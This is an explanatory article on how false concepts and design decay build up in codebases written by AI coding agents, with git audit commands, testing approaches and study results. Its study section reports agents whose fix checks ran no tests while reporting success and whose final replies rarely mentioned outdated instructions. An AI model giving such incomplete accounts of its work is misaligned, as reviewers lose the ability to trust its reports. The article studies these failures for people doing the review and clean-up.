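Some damage doesn't show in any one pull request. The software company 37signals used AI heavily in the last months of work on Basecamp 5, its project management product, and in February 2026 it let designers build features by prompting agents. David Heinemeier Hansson, the company's chief technology officer, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH* that each pull request could perhaps have been justified on its own, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to clean it up by hand.

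In July, on 37signals' own podcast (*AI challenges in software development*), Hansson explained part of the cause. A human developer might suggest a version with 90% of the benefit for 10% of the complexity, but an agent builds what the designer asked for, even if it takes 700 lines where 35 would do. After merging such code directly a couple of times, the company adopted a rule that designers can build a working version on a separate branch, but a senior programmer must review any Ruby or JavaScript before it is merged. The programmer may throw out all the code and keep only the idea and the design.

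A false guarantee can build up in the same way, although Hansson doesn't mention false concepts and says that things are quite different now that models have improved. In the shop, each new handler that omits the check for a charge looks reasonable because it matches the ones before it. A reviewer who sees one pull request at a time should sometimes read all the handlers together and ask what they all rely on.

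The second case shows how much depends on who reviews the work. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter develops VIDE, a program that finds cosmic voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. Coding agents helped him rewrite its core over several weeks, as he recounts in Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026). The new version was ten times faster and handled the ragged edges of a sky survey in a more sophisticated way. Agents also made the plots and drafted the commentary. He writes that their answers showed no hesitation when he checked their reasoning, and that he had no doubts.

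In February 2026, Sutter presented the work to his collaborators. Ten minutes in, one of them asked about the edges, and Sutter answered easily. The collaborator asked again and pointed, and Sutter saw that the method was wrong, along with everything that depended on it. He doesn't explain the mistake, so it could have been a misapplied idea, an invented one or an ordinary error. Sutter had two decades of experience and had created VIDE, but he didn't notice the mistake until someone who hadn't spent weeks with the agents' explanations questioned him. He thinks a couple of hours testing the new method would have exposed the problem.

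A reviewer could check such code against an independently developed method. *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI* describes how the cosmologist Andrew Jaffe checked a program called Almanac against an algorithm that he and two colleagues had devised about 30 years earlier, which answers the same statistical question by a very different technique. Claude wrote the new software for the older algorithm, but worked from their published paper and related code. The two methods agreed on large areas of sky. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a second program by the same agent would be, because the older method had a separate origin. The comparison didn't explain the trouble that Jaffe was having with other data.

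### Testing without reading the code

If reading misses half of the wrong assertions, a team might better spend its time on tests. Glyph claims in *What Is Code Review For?* that a person can't review more than 400 lines at once. At 400 lines per sitting, keeping up with the OpenAI product that Lopopolo describes would have taken about 17 sittings a day. Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

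Luu argues this from experience at Centaur, which designed x86 processors. The company did no code review by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Roughly 80% of the machines ran new random tests, and the rest reran old tests that had once found a bug. Rerunning all the old tests took three months, so engineers ran a selection that took about ten minutes before each commit. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

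Luu estimates that typical software companies that rely on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur. Luu has heard many reasons why Centaur's methods can't work for ordinary software, but says they worked in every case where someone had named an obstacle. The methods took about 55% of the company's effort. But Luu argues that even a small amount of fuzzing is worthwhile, and colleagues who tried it found bugs immediately.

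Centaur had an outside standard for the right result of each instruction, because its x86 processors had to run the same programs as Intel's and AMD's. The shop has no outside standard for how to treat a duplicate refund request.

Luu also finds that models are poor at writing tests without help. The fuzzers they generate often find serious bugs within minutes but miss basic cases. Luu has not been able to build a loop of agents that improves the testing without outside feedback, such as occasional advice from a person, measurements from the running product or support tickets.

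Teams that rely on tests usually combine them with other checks. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, whom Willison quotes, lists automatic style rules, tests, fuzzers that run daily, and automated code and security reviews. Hansson wrote none of the code in the latest version of his Linux system, Omarchy, by hand. He reviewed the overall structure of all the code, read the critical parts line by line, and left much of the interface code unread.

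Heavy testing of this kind should catch nearly every call to a missing component. It should also catch many misapplied ideas and false guarantees, if the tests reproduce the real conditions and somebody has stated the right outcome. In the shop, a random test that restarts workers would probably show that the account-order guarantee is false even if nobody had read the comment that mentions it, but somebody would still have to remove the comment.

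Tests are much less useful against an invented rule, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests, because tests written for the rule pass every time. Luu's support tickets might reveal the rule later, if a customer who was owed two identical refunds complains about receiving only one.

Tests also don't catch empty names or needless designs, such as the "settlement coherence layer" and the Greenhouse tombstones. Lalit Maganti, quoted by Willison, writes that implementation has a right answer, at least locally, but design doesn't. Maganti spent weeks on AI-suggested designs that proved unsound under scrutiny.

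These concepts show up in new names, in the requirements that tests enforce, and in comments that explain why the code leaves out a check. A reviewer can read those parts without reading the rest of the code. In the shop's pull request, they are one comment and one test, and the reviewer should ask about both who says that the charge comes first.

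## Tracing and removing a false concept already in use

A review of one pull request rarely exposes a false concept that the project adopted months ago, because the new code is consistent with the old. Finding one requires auditing the whole project. The procedure below is based on how false concepts spread, but nobody appears to have tested it.

1. Collect the terms and guarantees that recur in the project.
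2. Rank them by how much code depends on them.
3. Find each one's first occurrence in the version history.
4. Follow its citations until they reach outside evidence or lead back to text that agents wrote.
5. Test the claim.

Most projects use Git, and its search command finds many of the candidates. `git grep -inE "guarantee|always|never|cannot happen"` lists every line in the current files that contains one of those expressions. Many of the lines will be harmless, so an agent can do the first sorting. A reviewer can collect names from the glossary, the headings of the architecture document, and the project's folders and classes.

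It is better to rank claims by which code would have to change if they were false than by how often they are mentioned, and to start with claims that code relies on in place of a safeguard. A term can appear in 30 comments that affect nothing, while a guarantee that appears once may be the reason a dozen handlers lack a check.

### Searching the version history

`git grep -inE "account[-_ ]?order"` shows where the online shop's account-order guarantee appears today, including in names such as `account_order` and `accountOrder`. To find where it came from, a reviewer can run this command:

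`git log --all --reverse -i -S"account-order"`

It lists the commits that changed how many times a file contains the phrase, oldest first. The top entry is usually the commit that introduced the phrase. Running `git show` with that commit's identifier prints the whole change, so the reviewer can see what the sentence originally cited.

Other searches cover some of the gaps.

| Search | What it finds | What it can miss |
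|---|---|---|
| `git log -S"account-order"` | Commits that add or remove the phrase | Other spellings, and a phrase that wraps onto a second line |
| `git log -i -G"account[-_ ]?order"` | Commits with a changed line that matches the pattern | Paraphrases and earlier names |
| `git log --grep="account-order"` | Commits whose message contains the phrase | Anything written only in files |
| `git log -L 40,44:refund.py` | Earlier versions of those five lines, whatever words they used | The history of text copied from another file |
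| `git blame -w -C refund.py` | The last commit that changed each line, ignoring changes in spacing | Everything before that commit |

A search for a term's origin can stop too early if the term was renamed. If an agent changed "per-account FIFO" to "account-order" in the design note, a search for "account-order" leads back only to the commit that made the change. That commit removes the old phrase where it adds the new one, so the reviewer can recognise the renaming and search again for "per-account FIFO".

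Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one. The search may then lead to a single commit that changed 60 files, with no sign of whether the design note or the handler came first. The pull request's page may still show the separate commits. Older history can also be missing, because automated systems often download only a project's latest commits. The oldest commit they have then looks like the one that introduced the concept. `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the rest.

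Paraphrases are the hardest to find. "A refund can't overtake its charge" makes the same claim as the account-order guarantee but shares no searchable phrase with it. An agent can look for sentences that imply the claim but may miss some, so the reviewer should also look for its effects on the code. In the shop, that means reading every refund handler and noting which ones don't check for a charge. None of these commands searches tickets, chat messages or an agent's notes outside the repository.

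### Why 120 mentions count as one claim

Suppose nobody catches the account-order guarantee, and a year later the search finds 120 mentions in 40 files.

| Kind of file | Files | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 22 | 61 |
| Tests | 9 | 24 |
| Documents and plans | 7 | 31 |
| Instruction files | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** | **120** |

The history search leads to one commit, which added the design note and the first refund handler. Of the 120 mentions, 75 cite nothing, 38 cite the architecture document, 7 cite the design note, and none cite the queue's documentation. The architecture document cites the design note, which originally cited nothing. An agent has since added a link from the design note to the architecture document, so the two now cite each other.

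A small calculation shows how little the repetition adds. Each mention changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the mention if the claim is true ÷ chance of the mention if it is false)

Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the queue keeps events in order, and thinks an agent is twice as likely to write the sentence in the design note if it is true as if it is false. The note raises the odds to 2 to 1. Two more writers who had each checked independently would raise them to 8 to 1. But an agent that copies the sentence would write the same words whether or not it is true, so after 119 copies the odds are still 2 to 1.

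Repeating a claim adds evidence only if the writer checked it, for example by reading the manual, and would have left it out if it were false. Some later mentions may have an independent source, so the reviewer should look for those. In the shop example there are none, so the guarantee is unsupported, though not yet disproved. The queue's manual may settle the question, or a test that stops a worker while it is processing a charge.

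### What documentation checkers find

DOCER, a tool built to find outdated references in README files and project wikis, can automate part of this work. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran it unchanged on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The tool extracts anything in an instruction file that looks like a name from the code, such as a function, constant or file path. It then searches for that name in the source code from when someone first committed the file and in the current code. If the name appears only in the earlier code, the tool reports it as outdated.

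DOCER extracted 29,454 candidate names and found 18,048 of them in the earlier code. Of those, 230 (1.3%) had since disappeared. The tool flagged at least one outdated name in 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 names and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The tool also misses outdated names added to an instruction file after its first commit, so 23.0% is a rough estimate. The method needs only `git grep`, and a team can run it automatically on every change.

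The tool would not catch the account-order guarantee. If an instruction file contained the line "`refund.py` relies on the ordering in `consumer.py`", the line would pass because both files exist, and the tool cannot check the claim about ordering. A constant called `ACCOUNT_ORDER` would also pass, because the code contains it.

DOCER can also miss invented components, because it treats any name that appears in neither version of the code as noise and discards it. Treude and Baltes list checking architectural claims among the open research problems.

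Such a checker can be more useful after a clean-up. Once the shop has deleted `ACCOUNT_ORDER` from its code, the checker should flag an instruction file that still mentions the constant, provided the constant was already in the code when someone first committed that file.

### The order of removal

If the claim turns out to be false, the shop should remove it in this order:

1. Correct the instruction files, saved notes, glossary and plans.
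2. Add a test that states the true behaviour.
3. Repair the code that depends on the concept.
4. Change the names and comments.

Correcting instruction files comes first because agents tend to follow them even when the files contradict the code. If a shop repaired its handlers first, the next agent might remove the new checks, much as Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file in Xu and Wu's experiment. Actively maintained projects also leave outdated instructions in place. Xu and Wu report that Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for the next 13 days and included an instruction to skip the newer patterns.

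The false concept also has to be removed from agents' own notes, on every developer's machine if the notes are stored there. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes a team that emptied an agent's session notes, and argues that this was safe partly because the version history kept the earlier text. If the notes are not under version control, someone should save a copy before changing them.

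The new test gives each handler a refund whose charge is missing and checks that the handler doesn't pay it. If the test is written before the repairs, it should fail on the faulty handlers. Those failures show that the test can detect the problem, and they identify the handlers that need repair, including any whose code never mentions the guarantee. A team that can't merge failing tests can mark each one as an expected failure and remove the mark when the handler is repaired.

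Agents need supervision when they delete code. jonno.nz's *The check was never checking* reports a test of five leading models. Even the best made only 71.7% of the deletions in the programmers' own patches, although the models edited the right file for more than 92% of those deletions. An agent may wrap the old code in a condition instead of removing it. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, on the blog Perhaps worth considering, describes how agents also assume that any code they find is there for a reason and add fallbacks to preserve it. A reviewer should check that the old path is gone. Someone should also search the database for refunds the shop has already paid without a charge.

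Correcting names and comments comes last because people can use them to find the code that still needs fixing. Renaming `account_order` first would make the faulty handlers harder to find without fixing them.

A small repair should go into a single pull request. With 22 source files to examine, the shop may need several, and an agent could copy an unrepaired handler before someone merges the last pull request. To help prevent this, the shop can add a temporary line to the instruction file: "Some older refund handlers lack this check. Do not copy them."

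### Deleting the concept or leaving a correction

The simplest clean-up is to delete every mention of the false concept, but then later agents can't know that someone considered the idea and rejected it. In an example from Pan (2026), *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent*, a developer deletes an unused module, and the next day a new agent session decides that the project is missing a helper and writes the module again. Pan recommends recording such negative decisions in the codebase.

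*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting an outdated line with correcting it. The study used three lines from the instruction files of real projects, each of which named a path that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left outdated, deleted or corrected, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

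| What the line described | Left outdated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No agent looked for the file in the last row because no task needed it. The 20 runs in the middle row are the most relevant to false concepts, because those agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the surrounding code without being told about it. An agent that reads a dozen handlers that don't check for a charge could infer the account-order guarantee in the same way. This is only an analogy, since the study concerned outdated paths, and an agent can discover that a path is outdated by trying it.

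Deleting the test command didn't save any work either. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the command outdated or deleted, and 5.8 with it corrected. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, yet the command line reported success. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so the problem didn't show in the results. No agent changed an instruction file in any run, although their task was only to fix the bug. The final reply mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. Teams therefore can't rely on agents to correct these files while doing other work.

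A model can also reintroduce a rejected idea from its training. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains that agents keep choosing deprecated tools because years of old tutorials outweigh a few months of new documentation. Text about queues that keep messages in order is probably common in training data too.

A badly written correction can preserve the false concept it was meant to remove. *The comment paradox* warns that models can reconstruct a bad idea from partly removed code, and that telling them to ignore commented-out code helps only a little. Corrections also accumulate. *Catastrophic Remembering* (2026) reports that developers keep adding instructions but rarely remove any, based on tracking 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public repositories.

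A useful correction is therefore short, begins with the true behaviour, and includes none of the old code:

> Workers can process a refund before its charge, so every refund handler must check for the charge. The queue does not provide the "account-order guarantee" mentioned in older commits. [Name] checked this against the queue's manual on [date].

The shop needs this note because the false guarantee is plausible and could cost money. It can delete the "settlement coherence layer" without a note, because nobody is likely to invent it again under that name. The full note belongs beside the refund code, with at most one line in the instruction file. Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's team tried putting everything in one large instruction file and that this failed. Whoever removes the guarantee should also write in the commit message that it was false. Otherwise, an agent that searches the history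 might find only the commits that introduced it.

### Checking the result with a fresh session

To test the clean-up, the team can start a session without any notes from the clean-up and request something the concept used to influence. In the shop, they could request a handler for partial refunds without mentioning ordering. The reviewer then checks whether the handler looks for the charge and whether the old phrase has returned.

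The agent may not say where a false concept came from. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, agents in only 2 of the 133 runs cited the instruction file before first using the outdated path. The reviewer should therefore search everything the session loaded, including files the agent never explicitly opened.

One clean session is weak evidence that a false concept is gone. When the steps for adding a component had been deleted, 60 of 80 runs avoided the old folder, so a single check would have missed the problem three times out of four. At that rate, ten independent sessions would all have missed it about 6% of the time. All 20 runs that returned to the old folder began with a vague bug report rather than one that named the faulty function, so at least some of the test requests should be vague.

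### When the whole codebase has decayed

Some teams find the trouble so late that they give up on repair. In July 2025, HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, stopped reading the code its agents wrote. *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026) reports that the agents later hit a problem they couldn't solve. The site was down, and Horthy, the company's co-founder, had to dig through code that nobody had read for three months.

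According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, the experiment lasted three or four months, with light supervision. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The codebase grew to 30,000 to 40,000 lines, including a very complicated state machine with four processes that communicated through several channels. In High Leverage's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says the team threw the codebase out in November and December because starting again was easier than fixing everything wrong with it.

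This is one founder's recollection of work with 2025 models, and HumanLayer sells a product for keeping engineers involved. The accounts don't mention a false concept, and the elaborate design may have been real but unnecessary. Horthy's advice about repair is still useful to someone with audit results. Horthy almost always throws away the changes that come from a general request to refactor code, and finds that pointing to a specific bad pattern works better.

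Joe Ruscio, the podcast's host, gives another example of late review. An agent took about a day to write the configuration for a startup's cloud servers. The founders expected to review it in a day or two, but spent three weeks taking it apart and ended up with about a fifth of the original.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decay in agents running on 15 models, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files and later requires support for five more languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

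No agent completed a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That score includes the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can spoil every later result.

The researchers also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

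Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 200. A program with only these 11 functions has an erosion of 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. The researchers then applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects.

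| Measure | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The last row is harder to interpret than the others because a commit to an established project may be tiny, while each stage of the benchmark adds a feature. Agents told to avoid common kinds of bad code started with better code, but in most cases its quality still declined from stage to stage.

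Newer models probably do better. When HumanLayer ran six of the problems, the newer models Fable and Sol each passed 10 of the 30 stages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Horthy doesn't consider such a small test conclusive, but defects still accumulated with every model.

HumanLayer's account and *SlopCodeBench* are both about general decline in code quality, so they can't show how often false concepts make a codebase impractical to repair. Messy code doesn't necessarily rely on false claims, and even a tidy 20-line refund handler can rely on the false account-order guarantee. A rebuild removes a false concept only if it doesn't reuse the old documents unchecked. If the shop discarded its code but gave the agents the old architecture document to plan from, the new refund handlers could lack the same check.
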